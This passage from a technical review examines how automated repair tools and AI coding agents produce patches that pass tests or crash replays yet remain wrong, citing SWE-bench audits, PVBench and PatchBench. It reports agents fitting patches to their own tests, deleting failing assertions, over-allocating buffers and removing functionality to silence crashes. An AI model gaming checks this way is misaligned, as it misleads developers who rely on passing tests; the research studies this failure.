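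Lunghi and colleagues ran a better-controlled experiment. They gave analyser warnings to three models, either during generation or in a repair loop, and judged the finished programs by other means. They made 12 comparisons between code produced with and without the warnings, on tasks chosen because analysers tend to flag the solutions. The share of working programs with no warnings rose significantly in all 12, by 12 to 48 percentage points. An independent security judge confirmed a significant gain in only two.

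Both gains came from DeepSeek-V4.1-flash. The better of the methods that intervened during generation raised the model's share of working, secure programs from 52.5% to 64.4%. But asking the model to criticise and revise its own code without an analyser raised the share to 63.5%, so much of the improvement may have come from revision rather than the warnings. Another language model judged the programs. Two human experts agreed with each other on only 33 of 50 programs, and the judge agreed with them on 85% of those 33.

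A second analyser would have been a poor substitute for that judge. Bandit gave fewer warnings when Semgrep guided the models, but the two tools share rules for the most common problems in these tasks, so a clean Bandit scan added little independent evidence.

In another set of tasks, the models had to write web applications that accepted connections from outside their container. Semgrep has a rule against the setting that allows this. The researchers told the models to follow a recommendation only if it didn't conflict with the task, but the models removed the required setting in 79 of 83 cases. With DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the share of applications that the researchers could attack successfully fell from 32% to 22%, partly because the attacks could no longer reach them. The share that passed the functional tests also fell, from 66% to 48%.

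## Fixing code until the tests pass

A passing test is usually better evidence than a clean scan, because it depends on what the program does and not just on how its code is written. But when a tool revises a patch until the tests pass, the program can still fail on other inputs, including ones it handled correctly before. Since 2015, researchers have measured how often this happens, first with tools that searched for patches mechanically and later with agents.

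### What the first repair tools had fixed

GenProg's developers reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 defects in large C programs. Of two later tools, RSRepair, which tried random edits, reportedly fixed all 24 defects its developers chose, and AE reportedly fixed 54 of the 105. For *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015), Qi, Long and colleagues obtained the patches, reran them on the tools' own tests, and compared the patched programs' output with the correct output. They then analysed every patch that passed.

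| Tool | Patches examined | Right output on the tool's own tests | Correct | Defects fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 414 | 110 | 5 | 2 of 105 |
| RSRepair | 120 | 44 | 4 | 2 of 24 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 3 | 3 of 105 |

Most of the patches had never passed the tests. The fault was in the test harness, the software that runs the tests and collects the results. For the image library libtiff, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only whether the program exited with the success code, and ignored the image it produced. Of GenProg's 155 patches for libtiff, 137 gave wrong output.

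The PHP harness was also faulty. It ran PHP's test script, which is itself written in PHP, on the patched interpreter, so a bad patch could disrupt the script that was testing it. If the script crashed, the harness discarded the part of the exit status that records a crash and treated the rest as a success. Only 29 of GenProg's PHP patches gave the right output.

Of the patches that did pass, between 89% and 95% were wrong, depending on the tool. Qi and colleagues confirmed that each of these was wrong by writing a test that exposed it. Of the 181 passing patches, 163 were equivalent to deleting some code or making a function return early. Such a patch can pass when only one test uses the faulty feature, because removing the feature makes the failure go away. In libtiff, the patches removed a faulty check against integer overflow, which reopened an old security hole through which a remote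 attacker could run code.

The researchers then built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality. It found patches that passed the tests for 27 of the 105 defects and correct patches for 3. That was as many of each as the repair tool AE found, and more than GenProg, which found 18 and 2.

Stronger tests stopped GenProg's wrong patches from passing, but GenProg could rarely build correct ones. Qi and colleagues corrected the harness, added the tests that had exposed the wrong patches, and reran GenProg on the defects it had patched incorrectly. It produced 13 new patches for two defects, all of them wrong. After the researchers added tests to catch those as well, it produced none.

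### Scoring patches on a second set of tests

In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015), Smith, Barr and colleagues avoided having to study each patch by hand. They collected 998 faulty programs that students had submitted in a beginners' C course. The six assignments were small, with model solutions of 13 to 24 lines, and each had two independent test suites. The instructor wrote one suite from the assignment's requirements. KLEE, a test-generation program, produced most of the other from the instructor's solution, aiming to reach every branch of it.

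The researchers gave the instructor's tests to GenProg and TrpAutoRepair (later called RSRepair) and ran each tool repeatedly on the 778 programs that failed at least one of those tests. Whenever a patch passed all the tests the tool had been given, the researchers ran it on the KLEE tests, which the tool had never used.

Each tool patched nearly 60% of the programs at least once. The median patch passed only 75% of the held-out tests. Patches were better when the tool had more of the instructor's tests to work with. But if a program already passed most of its tests, both tools were more likely to break held-out tests than to fix them. This is worrying for mature software, which usually passes nearly all of its tests.

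The origin of the tests also mattered. When the researchers swapped the suites, patches built on the generated tests did much worse on the instructor's. One assignment shows how. The function med should return the middle one of three numbers, and a student's version failed to return anything when the first number was the largest and the third was the median. GenProg's patch included these lines:

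```
if (n2 < n1)
    return n3;
```

Only one test in the generated suite, med(2, 0, 1), has a second number smaller than the first. Its correct answer happens to be the third number, so the patch passes. But the patched function returns 8 for med(6, 2, 8), where the student's faulty version correctly returned 6. On the instructor's seven tests, the patch fixed one case and broke two.

Smith and colleagues also scored the students' own final versions. The course's grading system had shown students how many of the instructor's tests they passed, but not the tests themselves, and let them resubmit as often as they liked. The students' fixes overfitted too, and the difference between students and tools was not statistically significant. This doesn't show that the two are equally good, and the students were novices working on very short programs. The result fits the earlier point about hidden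 tests, since a pass count alone can guide someone towards code that suits the tests.

Two possible remedies made no measurable difference: trimming GenProg's patches to the smallest change that still passed the tests, and combining several patches for the same bug by taking a majority vote on each output.

### How SWE-bench grades a patch

Most research on repair agents now uses SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023 with 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task starts from a GitHub issue (a bug report or feature request) that the project's developers resolved with a pull request. The agent receives the text of the issue and a copy of the project from before the fix, but not the developers' tests for the fix.

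When the agent submits its patch, the benchmark adds those tests and runs two groups, the FAIL_TO_PASS (reproduction) tests and the PASS_TO_PASS (regression) tests. The agent's patch resolves the task if it passes both groups, as the developers' own fix (the reference patch) does. SWE-bench Lite is a subset of 300 tasks. OpenAI released another subset, SWE-bench Verified, in 2024, and in describing the grading it treats a patch that passes the FAIL_TO_PASS tests as solving the issue.

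If the agent submits once and learns nothing about the result beforehand, this is a held-out check, which gives much better evidence than the early tools offered. But developers write such tests mainly to confirm their own fix and have no particular reason to anticipate the mistakes in someone else's.

### Tests that agents write for themselves

An agent working on an issue usually has no test that reproduces the problem. The issue describes the problem in prose, and the project's existing tests mostly pass on the faulty code, so they can reveal that a patch broke something but can't confirm that it fixed the issue. Wu and colleagues say this is why agents write their own tests. Agentless, for example, uses the tests it generates to choose among candidate patches.

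Ahmed and colleagues measured how often wrong patches pass such tests, using 449 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Agentless generated a patch for each task, and a tool called e-Otter++ generated a reproduction test from the issue. A patch counted as accepted if the test failed on the old code and passed on the patched code. The researchers then ran the developers' withheld tests on the accepted patches.

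If the generated test did not accept the patch, a refinement loop began. A model looked at the patched functions, the test and the output of the failed runs, and decided whether the code or the test was at fault. It then revised whichever it had chosen, for up to 15 rounds. The loop kept a revision if it scored higher on a formula that combined the two test results with the share of changed lines that the test ran.

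| Model | Accepted before refinement | Of these, failed the withheld tests | Accepted after refinement | Of these, failed the withheld tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 229 | 50 (21.8%) | 251 | 64 (25.5%) |
| GPT-4o | 176 | 58 (33.0%) | 198 | 71 (35.9%) |

Most of the wrong patches existed before refinement started, so the refinement loop is only part of the problem. When a single patch and a single test were produced separately, the false discovery rate was already between a fifth and a third.

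Some of the patches that refinement added were plainly fitted to the test. In the astronomy library Astropy, one reported bug was that double quotes were turning into single ones. The model's patch chained three text replacements to produce the output the test required. In other cases the model accessed private parts of a program to pass the test, which the researchers regard as a security risk. An agent that can edit its test could also weaken it, but in these runs the models mostly changed the code.

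Ahmed and colleagues tried to reduce the overfitting by hiding information from the model:

| What the model saw during refinement | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: newly accepted, failed withheld tests | GPT-4o: newly accepted, failed withheld tests |
|---|---|---|
| The test and details of the failure | 22, 15 | 22, 13 |
| Details of the failure only | 18, 13 | 17, 12 |
| Only that the test had not yet succeeded | 14, 8 | 16, 11 |

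In every setting, more than half of the new patches were wrong, and the numbers are too small to rank the settings. (The paper's text gives 14 instead of 15 for the first figure.) The models overfit even when they knew only that a patch had failed. The gains were also smaller than the counts of new passing patches suggest. In the first setting, Claude produced seven new patches that passed the withheld tests, but one of those tasks already had a passing patch and two other tasks went from passing to failing, so the net gain was four tasks.

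In another experiment, the researchers let the loop use the developers' real reproduction tests and withheld only the regression tests. The share of accepted patches that failed fell to 5.8% for Claude (13 of 223) and 11.3% for GPT-4o (22 of 194). This suggests that most of the earlier wrong patches were accepted because the generated test captured the issue badly, and that fewer were wrong because they broke something elsewhere. Part of the drop is automatic, though, because the loop was now using one of the two sets of tests that determine whether a patch fails. Claude resolved only 14 more tasks with the real tests than with the generated ones.

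Wu and colleagues report two further measurements of generated tests. In SWT-Bench, a benchmark for reproduction tests, researchers used generated tests to filter candidate fixes. Only 47.8% of the fixes that passed the filter were right by the benchmark's own tests, and the filter rejected four fifths of the right ones. SWEPatchTest runs generated tests on a large pool of patches instead of just the old and reference versions of the code. The best configuration produced tests that failed on the old code and passed on the reference for 59% of the tasks. Its tests also accepted every sampled patch labelled correct and rejected every one labelled wrong on only 9% of the tasks. This second standard is hard to meet, especially as the number of sampled patches grows, but it is closer to what a judge of patches has to do.

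GPT-4o dates from 2024 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from early 2025, so Ahmed and colleagues' percentages may not apply to the agents of late 2026. The rates may have risen or fallen. Newer models write better patches and better tests, but Iyengar found that a stronger model's mistakes can be harder for tests to catch.

### When the patch and the test share a misreading

Requiring a test to fail on the old code and pass on the new code ensures that the test distinguishes between them, but not that it checks for the right result. If an agent misunderstands the issue and then writes both the patch and the test, the patch will pass the test because both reflect the same misunderstanding.

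A user of SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, reported that creating a point with ordinary coordinates failed with the message "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted" when SymPy's automatic evaluation was off. The library checks each coordinate with a function, im(), that returns its imaginary part. With evaluation off, im() returns an unevaluated expression, which Python treats as true even if it would work out to zero, so the library treated every point as imaginary. The developers changed the check to test explicitly whether the imaginary part is zero.

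An agent called CodeStory made a different change, which skips the check whenever evaluation is off. The reported error disappears, but the code now accepts a point with an imaginary coordinate.

If an agent with this understanding of the issue also wrote the test, it would probably switch evaluation off, create an ordinary point and expect no error. The test would fail on the old code and pass on the patch, as required. A more thorough agent might add a second test to check that an imaginary coordinate is also accepted with evaluation off. That test would pass on the wrong patch and fail on the developers' correct one.

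For mistakes of this kind, f is close to 1 however many tests the agent writes, because each new test follows from the same reading of the issue. A second model might read it differently, but an ambiguous issue can mislead both. The expected result needs to come from somewhere else, such as the documentation or the person who reported the problem.

### Audits of patches that passed SWE-bench

CodeStory's patch also passed SWE-bench's withheld tests. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) present it as an example from their audit of 877 patches in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* The patches came from three agents, CodeStory, Learn-by-interact and OpenHands, and all 877 had passed the grading of SWE-bench Verified.

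SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed in their pull request. The researchers first ran all of each project's existing tests, except unreliable ones and tests of coding style, and 68 of the patches (7.8%) failed at least one test that the reference patch passed. One patch for the web framework Django changed how the program encodes session data in an old format, apparently in a way that the existing decoding function could not read. The project already had a test for this, but SWE-bench did not run it.

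They then built a differential testing tool, PatchDiff. It shows a language model the agent's patch and the reference patch and asks for a test that one patch passes and the other fails. It keeps a test only if the passing patch passes it 20 times in a row. PatchDiff found a difference for 260 patches (29.6%), of which 215 had passed the full developer suite. It missed 23 of the 68 patches that the developers' tests had already shown to be wrong, so neither check could replace the other.

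A difference is not necessarily a mistake. Wu and colleagues point out that a test may use an input for which nobody specified a result, or detect an incidental change by the developers. The researchers therefore inspected 77 of the 260 patches and judged 22 wrong, 4 right and 51 uncertain. Half of the 22 wrong patches had already failed the developers' full test suite.

From this sample, Wang, Pradel and Liu estimate that about 11% of all 877 patches were wrong, counting only the clear cases. If all the uncertain patches were wrong too, the same calculation would give about 31%. Neither figure includes wrong patches that both kinds of testing missed.

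Of the 22 wrong patches, 11 resolved the issue but broke something else, as the SymPy patch did, and 6 fixed only part of the problem. Three included a needless, harmful change, such as a duplicated line that added an item to a list twice. The other two had plain programming errors. One of these, also for SymPy, tried to catch an exception type that the file never defined, which in Python causes an error only when an exception occurs. Across the whole sample, the difference came from something extra in the agent's patch in 21 cases and from something missing in only 4.

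*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that some patches had passed because SWE-bench, the field's most popular benchmark, misread the test results. SWE-bench identifies which tests passed by searching the test log for certain patterns. In Django's logs, one entry can run over two lines, and the parser sometimes recorded a phrase from the second line, such as "Regression for #9362", as the test's name and lost track of the real one. After the researchers repaired the parser, 64 patches recorded as passing in SWE-bench Lite and 79 in SWE-bench Verified turned out to be wrong. This is a milder version of the harness faults of 2015.

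The same researchers had GPT-4o write additional tests, and reviewed by hand any case where an agent's patch and the reference patch gave different results. They found 36 tasks with inadequate tests. Of the patches that had passed on those tasks, 170 of 599 were wrong in SWE-bench Lite and 92 of 584 in SWE-bench Verified. These shares are high partly because they cover only tasks with weak tests.

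One task concerned seaborn, a Python charting library, which needed to fit a curve to data with missing values. The original test removed x and y values together. An agent's patch dropped missing x values and missing y values separately and raised an error if the two lists had different lengths, so it failed when only an x was missing. Worse, judging from the code, it would fit a curve to wrongly paired numbers without raising an error if one x and one y were missing from different rows, because the lengths would then match.

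In the largest and most recent audit, *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) strengthened the tests of SWE-bench Verified in two stages. They first wrote tests for code relevant to the fix that the existing tests didn't reach. They then generated patches that looked right but were wrong, and added tests to reject them. The new tests covered half of the 500 tasks and rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 previously passing patches from the 30 leading agents (19.8%). The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place.

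Wu and colleagues report that they inspected all 500 tasks before the main evaluation and found 53 with new tests that were tied to details of the reference patch. They revised or removed those tests. Some of the 2,184 rejections may still be wrong for the same reason, since the researchers used the reference patch to build the tests.

The 19.8% rate is much higher than the 7.8% that Wang, Pradel and Liu got from the developers' own tests, but this doesn't show that newer agents make more mistakes, because the two studies used different patches and different checks. Yu, Cao and colleagues designed their checks specifically to catch wrong patches. Their audit appeared in March 2026, so it covers none of the models released later that year. A project's maintainers might still refuse to merge a patch that passes all of these tests.

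### Tests that reject correct patches

A test can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team confirmed any problem they found. In 59.4% of the tasks, faults in the tests or the description made the task extremely difficult or impossible.

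This percentage applies only to the hard tasks that OpenAI selected. It corresponds to 82 tasks, about 16% of the full 500, and the audit gives no estimate for the others. SWE-bench Verified was supposed to be free of these faults. To create it, OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and kept the ones that seemed sound.

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. One task was to make Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, show type information in its diagrams. The developers' fix added a function called get_annotation, and their tests imported it by name. The name did not appear in the issue, so a correct patch that called the function something else, or did without it, would fail before any test ran.

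In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that weren't part of the task. For example, a SymPy pull request had fixed three problems in a single function, and the benchmark's description covered only one of them. Models often fixed that one correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

In the earlier formula, overly strict tests lower t, the share of correct patches that pass. With c at 0.5 and f at 0.2, a passing patch is correct with probability 0.83 if all correct patches pass, and 0.71 if only half do. An overly strict test therefore rejects correct patches and also makes a pass weaker evidence that a patch is correct. It can also do harm in a repair loop, because the agent will discard a correct patch and continue until it finds something that fits the test.

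Passing a test that demands an unstated detail can be a sign that the model has seen the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had classed as almost impossible. In one Django task, the tests required a parameter, edit_only, that the issue didn't explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning included a reference to Django adding such a parameter in about version 4.1. When OpenAI probed GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, each could reproduce the reference patch or exact details of the description for some tasks. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommends SWE-Bench Pro, which gives agents more explicit requirements. Wu and colleagues note that the tests in SWE-Bench Pro can still reject valid alternatives, as its creators acknowledge.

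The two kinds of error can partly cancel out in an agent's overall score if the benchmark accepts about as many wrong patches as it rejects correct ones, but that doesn't help a developer who has to decide whether to accept a single patch.

### New vulnerabilities in generated patches

Functional tests rarely include attacks on the program, so a patch can resolve its issue and also open a security hole. In *Are AI-Generated Fixes Secure?*, Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee (2025) looked for new vulnerabilities in patches for SWE-bench issues. They ran Semgrep, Bandit and CodeQL on the files before and after each patch, and counted a vulnerability only if at least two of the three analysers reported it in the same file.

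Llama 3.3, working without an agent but told which files to change, introduced 185 new vulnerabilities across about 21,000 issues, compared with 20 in the developers' own patches. The most common kinds in Llama's patches let an attacker run system commands or Python code. New vulnerabilities were still uncommon, at fewer than one per hundred issues.

The researchers also examined published patches from three agents for the 2,294 issues in SWE-bench's test set. They found new vulnerabilities in 3 files in AutoCodeRover's patches, 2 in HoneyComb's and 195 in OpenHands's. Of those 195 files, 47 were tests or were scripts that the agent had written to reproduce the problem. The other 148 came from only 15 issues, and three issues accounted for 124 of them. One OpenHands patch had more than 500,000 lines. The agent's large total therefore comes mostly from a few runs that went wrong, and a limit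 on patch size would have stopped at least the largest.

A plausible repair can be unsafe. A Django issue reported that some validation rules produced invalid database queries. The developers fixed this by removing the part of the expression that caused the error. OpenHands instead bypassed Django's normal query system and assembled the query as text, inserting field names directly. Sajadi and colleagues judge that this could resolve the issue but would let a malicious field name alter the query. A functional test that used ordinary field names would still pass.

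These counts cover every patch that the systems generated, and the three agents resolved only 22% to 29% of the issues, so the counts don't give the rate for patches that pass their tests. There are also likely to be more vulnerabilities than the analysers found, since Semgrep and Bandit missed nearly all the insecure programs in Lunghi and colleagues' experiment. Requiring two analysers to agree removes false alarms but also excludes more real problems.

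## Fixing crashes and exploits by replaying the same input

A patched program passes a proof-of-concept (PoC) replay as long as it doesn't crash, even if it returns a wrong answer or rejects valid input. Some security repair benchmarks, such as SEC-bench, accept a patch after one successful replay. Others also run the project's existing tests.

### What a crash report leaves out

When a program crashes, the sanitizer prints a stack trace, which lists the functions that have started but not yet finished, so it can omit the function that contains the fault. Suppose a function called `load` opens a file. It calls `parse_header`, which reads a length from the file, stores it and finishes. Then `load` calls `copy_data`, which copies that many bytes into a buffer that is too small, and the program crashes. If `parse_header` stored the wrong length, the fault is there, but the trace lists `copy_data`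 and `load` and omits `parse_header` because it has already finished.

The easiest way to stop this crash is to add a guard to copy_data that refuses any length larger than the buffer. That may be the right fix if the file is malformed. But if the file is valid and parse_header misread it, the guard will make the program reject it, and the crash trace looks the same in both cases.

*PatchBench* measured how closely an agent follows the trace. It tested Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with the model GPT-5.6 Sol on SEC-bench's 300 tasks. The agent stopped the crash in 97.3% of them, and 81% of its patches changed a function on the trace. In the 92 tasks where the developers had fixed the vulnerability outside the functions on the trace, 64% of the agent's patches still changed a function on the trace and passed the replay.

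### A compiler fault that crashes the virtual machine

One of those tasks, CVE-2022-1276, concerns mruby, an implementation of the Ruby programming language. Its compiler translates source code into simple instructions called bytecode, and its virtual machine then executes them.

The compiler and the virtual machine must agree on how to pass arguments to a method. If there are 14 or fewer, the compiler puts each one in its own register, a numbered storage slot. If there are 15 or more, it packs them all into an array and puts the array in a single register. The virtual machine uses the number of arguments to decide which layout to read.

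The fault affects assignments to part of a string. Ruby treats s[0, 2] = "xy" as a method call whose three arguments are the two numbers in the brackets and the new text. Any named arguments in the brackets take up one more slot. With 13 ordinary arguments in the brackets, the named arguments and the new text bring the total to 15, and the compiler should pack them. One line of the compiler correctly sets the limit to 13 for this case, but a later condition compares the count with 14, so the compiler leaves exactly 13 ordinary arguments unpacked.

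The virtual machine then receives a count of 15 and reads the first register as an array. The register holds an ordinary value, so the machine reads memory it shouldn't touch and crashes. The compiler has already finished running by then, so the trace shows only the virtual machine's failure.

The developers corrected the condition in the compiler. The agent instead added a check in the virtual machine, at the point of the crash, that the first register really holds an array. The replay no longer crashes, but the compiler still produces the wrong bytecode, with two consequences:

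- The agent guarded only one of several routines that read arguments. A similar assignment to part of an array, rather than a string, still reads out of bounds.
- If the first argument happens to be a genuine array, it passes the new check. The virtual machine unpacks that array as if it were the whole argument list, and the method computes its result from the wrong values without reporting an error.

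The unpatched program presumably made the second mistake too, but its crashes on other inputs at least showed that something was wrong. This symptom fix removes some of those crashes.

### Testing the result as well as the crash

PVBench, the benchmark that includes the PHP range() bug, shows how often such patches pass the checks. Its 209 vulnerabilities come from 20 C or C++ projects, including PHP, the standard Python interpreter and Chrome's JavaScript engine. Yu and colleagues tested three repair systems with two models from 2025, running each combination five times on every vulnerability. Of the 6,270 attempts, 2,952 produced a patch that passed both the PoC replay and the project's existing tests. The researchers then ran the tests the developers had added when they fixed the same bugs.

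| System | Model | Passed PoC and existing tests | Of these, failed the new tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchAgent | Claude Sonnet 4 | 873 | 350 (40.1%) |
| PatchAgent | GPT-4.1 | 798 | 333 (41.7%) |
| San2Patch | Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 215 (49.8%) |
| San2Patch | GPT-4.1 | 396 | 191 (48.2%) |
| SWE-agent | Claude Sonnet 4 | 303 | 98 (32.3%) |
| SWE-agent | GPT-4.1 | 150 | 63 (42.0%) |
| **All** | | **2,952** | **1,250 (42.3%)** |

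(The paper gives 41.3% for SWE-agent with GPT-4.1, which doesn't match its own counts.)

The new tests use nearly the same input as the PoC. To write one, a developer runs the PoC on the fixed program and records the result as the expected behavior. Some tests compare the program's complete output with a stored copy. For HDF5, a library that other programs call, the test checks the value returned by each call in the sequence, and the call that used to crash must now return an error code. For Python, the test is a script that makes the faulty call and requires a particular type of error.

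Yu and colleagues compared all 1,250 failing patches with the developers' fixes. They put 680 down to a violation of the program's specification, as in the range() example, and 515 to a mistaken root cause. The other 55 followed the specification but used poor coding practices. (The percentages in the paper's text differ slightly from these counts.)

For example, the repair tool misidentified the root cause of a bug in Python's ast module, which represents source code as a tree. Every type of node in the tree must have an attribute that lists its parts. The PoC deletes this attribute and then creates a node, which crashes the interpreter. The tool added a guard to the general-purpose function where the crash occurred. The developers instead changed the code that creates nodes so that it no longer treats the attribute as optional.

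Another patch, for the compiler toolkit LLVM, put a guard in the right place, but the guard could still fail. To detect an overflow, it added two signed integers and checked that the sum was larger than the first. C++ doesn't define what happens when signed integers overflow, so a compiler may assume they never do and delete the check.

False discovery rates were high for null pointer dereferences (attempts to use an address that points to nothing) and stack buffer overflows. Yu and colleagues suggest that models apply the standard remedy for each, a null check or a bounds check, without looking for the underlying fault.

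The results also varied by vulnerability. For 65 of the 209, every patch that passed the usual checks also passed the new tests, while for 59, every such patch failed them. Another 71 had some of each, and 14 had no patch that passed the usual checks. Each vulnerability had up to 30 attempts, so for those 59, retrying or switching between these tools would only have produced more patches that failed the new tests.

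### Could the developers' tests be too strict?

A test written for one security fix may reject other valid fixes, as some of SWE-bench's tests do. One test for the image-metadata tool Exiv2 checks the exact messages and exit code. A test for the XML library libxml2 checks for a particular sentence about a circular definition. A patch that safely rejected the same file with a different message would fail, and an agent couldn't learn the required wording from the crash report.

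*I Tested Whether AI Can Fix Security Vulnerabilities. Well, It's Complicated* (2026) describes a smaller benchmark in which five security tests rejected valid alternative fixes. Correcting the tests raised each model's score by 3 to 7 percentage points.

Yu and colleagues reduced the risk by including only vulnerabilities whose fixes left the program's functions unchanged. They also reviewed by hand all 1,702 patches that passed the new tests:

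| Judgement | Patches |
|---|---|
| Equivalent to the developers' fix | 1,266 (74.4%) |
| Correct, but harder to recognise as correct | 208 (12.2%) |
| Correct, but less efficient | 56 (3.3%) |
| Wrong: gets around a check instead of fixing the fault | 172 (10.1%) |

Some of the 172 wrong patches allocated far more memory than the program needed, so that a bad index would still land inside the buffer. Others deleted a failing assertion (a condition that the program checks as it runs) or changed a variable just before it to make the condition true.

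This review counts the wrong patches that the tests accept, so it doesn't address the objection that they reject correct ones. The review of the 1,250 failures doesn't settle that either, because none of its three categories covers a valid alternative. The researchers assigned a patch to the "incorrect root cause" category whenever it edited a different function from the developers' patch, but such a patch could still be correct. For the 59 vulnerabilities where every patch failed, the bugs may have been hard, or the tests may have required something that no agent could have known.

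The false discovery rate would remain high even if many rejections were mistaken. If all 1,250 rejections were justified, those patches and the 172 that got around a check would make up 48% of accepted patches. If a third of the 1,250 were mistaken, the share would still be 34%.

### Crashes whose cause lies elsewhere

In September 2026, PatchBench tested newer models on crashes selected to make symptom fixes fail. Its 213 tasks come from 32 C and C++ projects in ARVO, a dataset of reproducible vulnerabilities. PatchBench includes a vulnerability only if the developers' fix lay outside the functions on the crash trace, and if the calls leading to the fix and the calls leading to the crash shared at most half their functions.

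Some of the recorded fixes didn't remove the cause of the crash, so they had to be checked by hand. For a bug in the graphics library Skia, ARVO listed a commit that only changed how the fuzzing program interprets its input files. The commit looked like a fix because the proof-of-concept file no longer triggered the crash.

Each agent received the source code, the sanitizer's report, the PoC, and separate commands to compile the program and replay the PoC. Its instructions were to fix the root cause and keep the program working correctly, but the prescribed verification step was to replay the PoC.

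The researchers then applied two kinds of check that the agents hadn't seen. To test security, they ran fuzzers on the unpatched program and collected other inputs that caused the same crash. The fuzzer that started from the PoC found a median of 33 such inputs per vulnerability. To test behaviour, they used inputs that crashed neither the faulty program nor a reference version with a hand-checked fix. On these inputs, the agent's version had to run without a sanitizer error and produce the same output as the reference version. It also had to pass the project's unit tests.

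| Agent and model | Stopped the original crash | Stopped all related crashes | Preserved behaviour | Passed everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 70.9% | 59.2% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 81.2% | 70.0% | 58.2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 68.1% | 56.8% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 64.8% | 44.1% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 56.8% | 42.3% |
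| **Average of all 11 agents** | **83.1%** | **65.9%** | **63.4%** | **45.3%** |

Judging fixes by the original proof of concept (PoC) alone inflated the success rate by a factor of 1.83 on average. It also gave a misleading ranking, since OpenHands with GPT-5 stopped the original crash far more often than OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash but solved slightly fewer tasks.

The factor would be smaller for a tool that also ran the project's tests, since the agents' versions passed those in only 80% of tasks on average. But unit tests would still have missed some bad patches, and without the comparison of outputs, the average success rate would have been 8.1 percentage points higher. The researchers inspected all 18 Codex patches that failed only this comparison and found that every one was wrong, so at least for Codex, the comparison wasn't rejecting valid alternatives.

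AutoPatchBench, an earlier benchmark that Meta (2025) also based on ARVO, runs a fuzzer on the patch and compares the program's internal state. PatchBench argues that comparing internal state can reject good patches, because two programs that behave identically may compute their results in different ways. It therefore compares only the program's final output.

In 81 tasks, Codex stopped the crash but failed the other checks. In 41 of these, its guard was too narrow. For example, it enlarged one array in the chemistry library RDKit just before the overflow, but the same malformed values could still overflow other arrays. Guards that were too broad, like the one in the range() patch, were less common.

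Other patches stopped every related crash but damaged the program. In Assimp, a library that loads 3D models, a loop skipped invalid faces without advancing its counter. Claude Code rewrote the loop with a new counter, which prevented the overflow but changed the number of faces in the resulting model. Buttercup, a system built for the AI Cyber Challenge, a US government security contest, patched the network-analysis library nDPI by deleting the whole block that extracted information about encrypted connections.

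Larger budgets helped very little. Raising the limit from $5 to $25 per task increased Codex's success rate from 59.2% to 61.5%, and all 11 agents failed on 67 of the tasks. An agent that relies on the replay has no failed check to prompt further work once the replay passes, so a larger budget alone is unlikely to reveal that a patch fixed only the symptom.

Even PatchBench's combined checks miss some errors. A manual review found that 7.1% of the Codex patches that passed every check (about 9 of 126) left part of the root cause unfixed. Counting these as failures would lower the agent's success rate from 59% to 55%.

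The factor of 1.83 shouldn't be applied to crashes in general, because PatchBench consists entirely of cases where the developers' fix lay outside the trace. On SEC-bench, that was true of only 31% of tasks. Agents seem to do better on less selective sets. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) tested ten combinations of agent and model and reviewed by hand the patches that passed automatic validation. *PatchBench* reports that, in this study, general-purpose agents with the best models patched the AI Cyber Challenge vulnerabilities well. It also cites a separate study of the contest in which 16% to 38% of patches were wrong despite passing every automatic check.

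### Patches that resemble the developers' own

As with SWE-bench, a model may have seen the official fixes for old vulnerabilities during training. The PatchBench researchers looked for signs of this on SEC-bench by scoring the similarity between each generated patch and the developers' patch:

DiffBLEU = 0.3 × token match + 0.3 × keyword-weighted token match + 0.2 × syntax match + 0.2 × data-flow match

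The two token scores compare the words and symbols (tokens) in the changed lines, and the other two compare the structure of the surrounding code. The measure ignores comments and treats added and removed lines separately. The researchers counted a patch as memorised if it scored above 0.75. They chose this threshold using 100 patches labelled by hand and tested it on another 100. Every patch above the threshold was substantially similar to the developers' patch, and so were 1.1% of those below it.

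| Model | Memorised, model alone | Memorised, model in an agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8.3% | 22.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.7% | 27.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 13.0% | 24.3% |

The researchers suggest that agents help the model recall the fix by giving it more of the surrounding code. The measurements don't establish this, because the people who labelled the patches judged whether they were similar, not where they came from. If fixing a bug takes only one bounds check, two programmers working independently may write nearly the same line. An agent can also compile its patch and replay the PoC, which the model alone could not do, and this feedback could bring its patches closer to the developers'.

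PatchBench moves each old fault into a newer version of the project and rewrites the code around it, so that the original patch no longer fits. The share of patches above the threshold fell to between 0% and 1.4%. But the faults were also harder to locate, and about 40% of the patches scored zero because the agent had edited a completely different place in the code, so the drop doesn't show how many of the earlier patches came from memory.

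A memorised patch may well be correct, but it is weak evidence of how the agent will do on a new bug. In the earlier formula, memory raises c, the share of candidate patches that are correct, only for old vulnerabilities. A patch that passes the same kind of replay on a new vulnerability would therefore be less likely to be correct than the agent's benchmark results suggest.

### The FLAWED study

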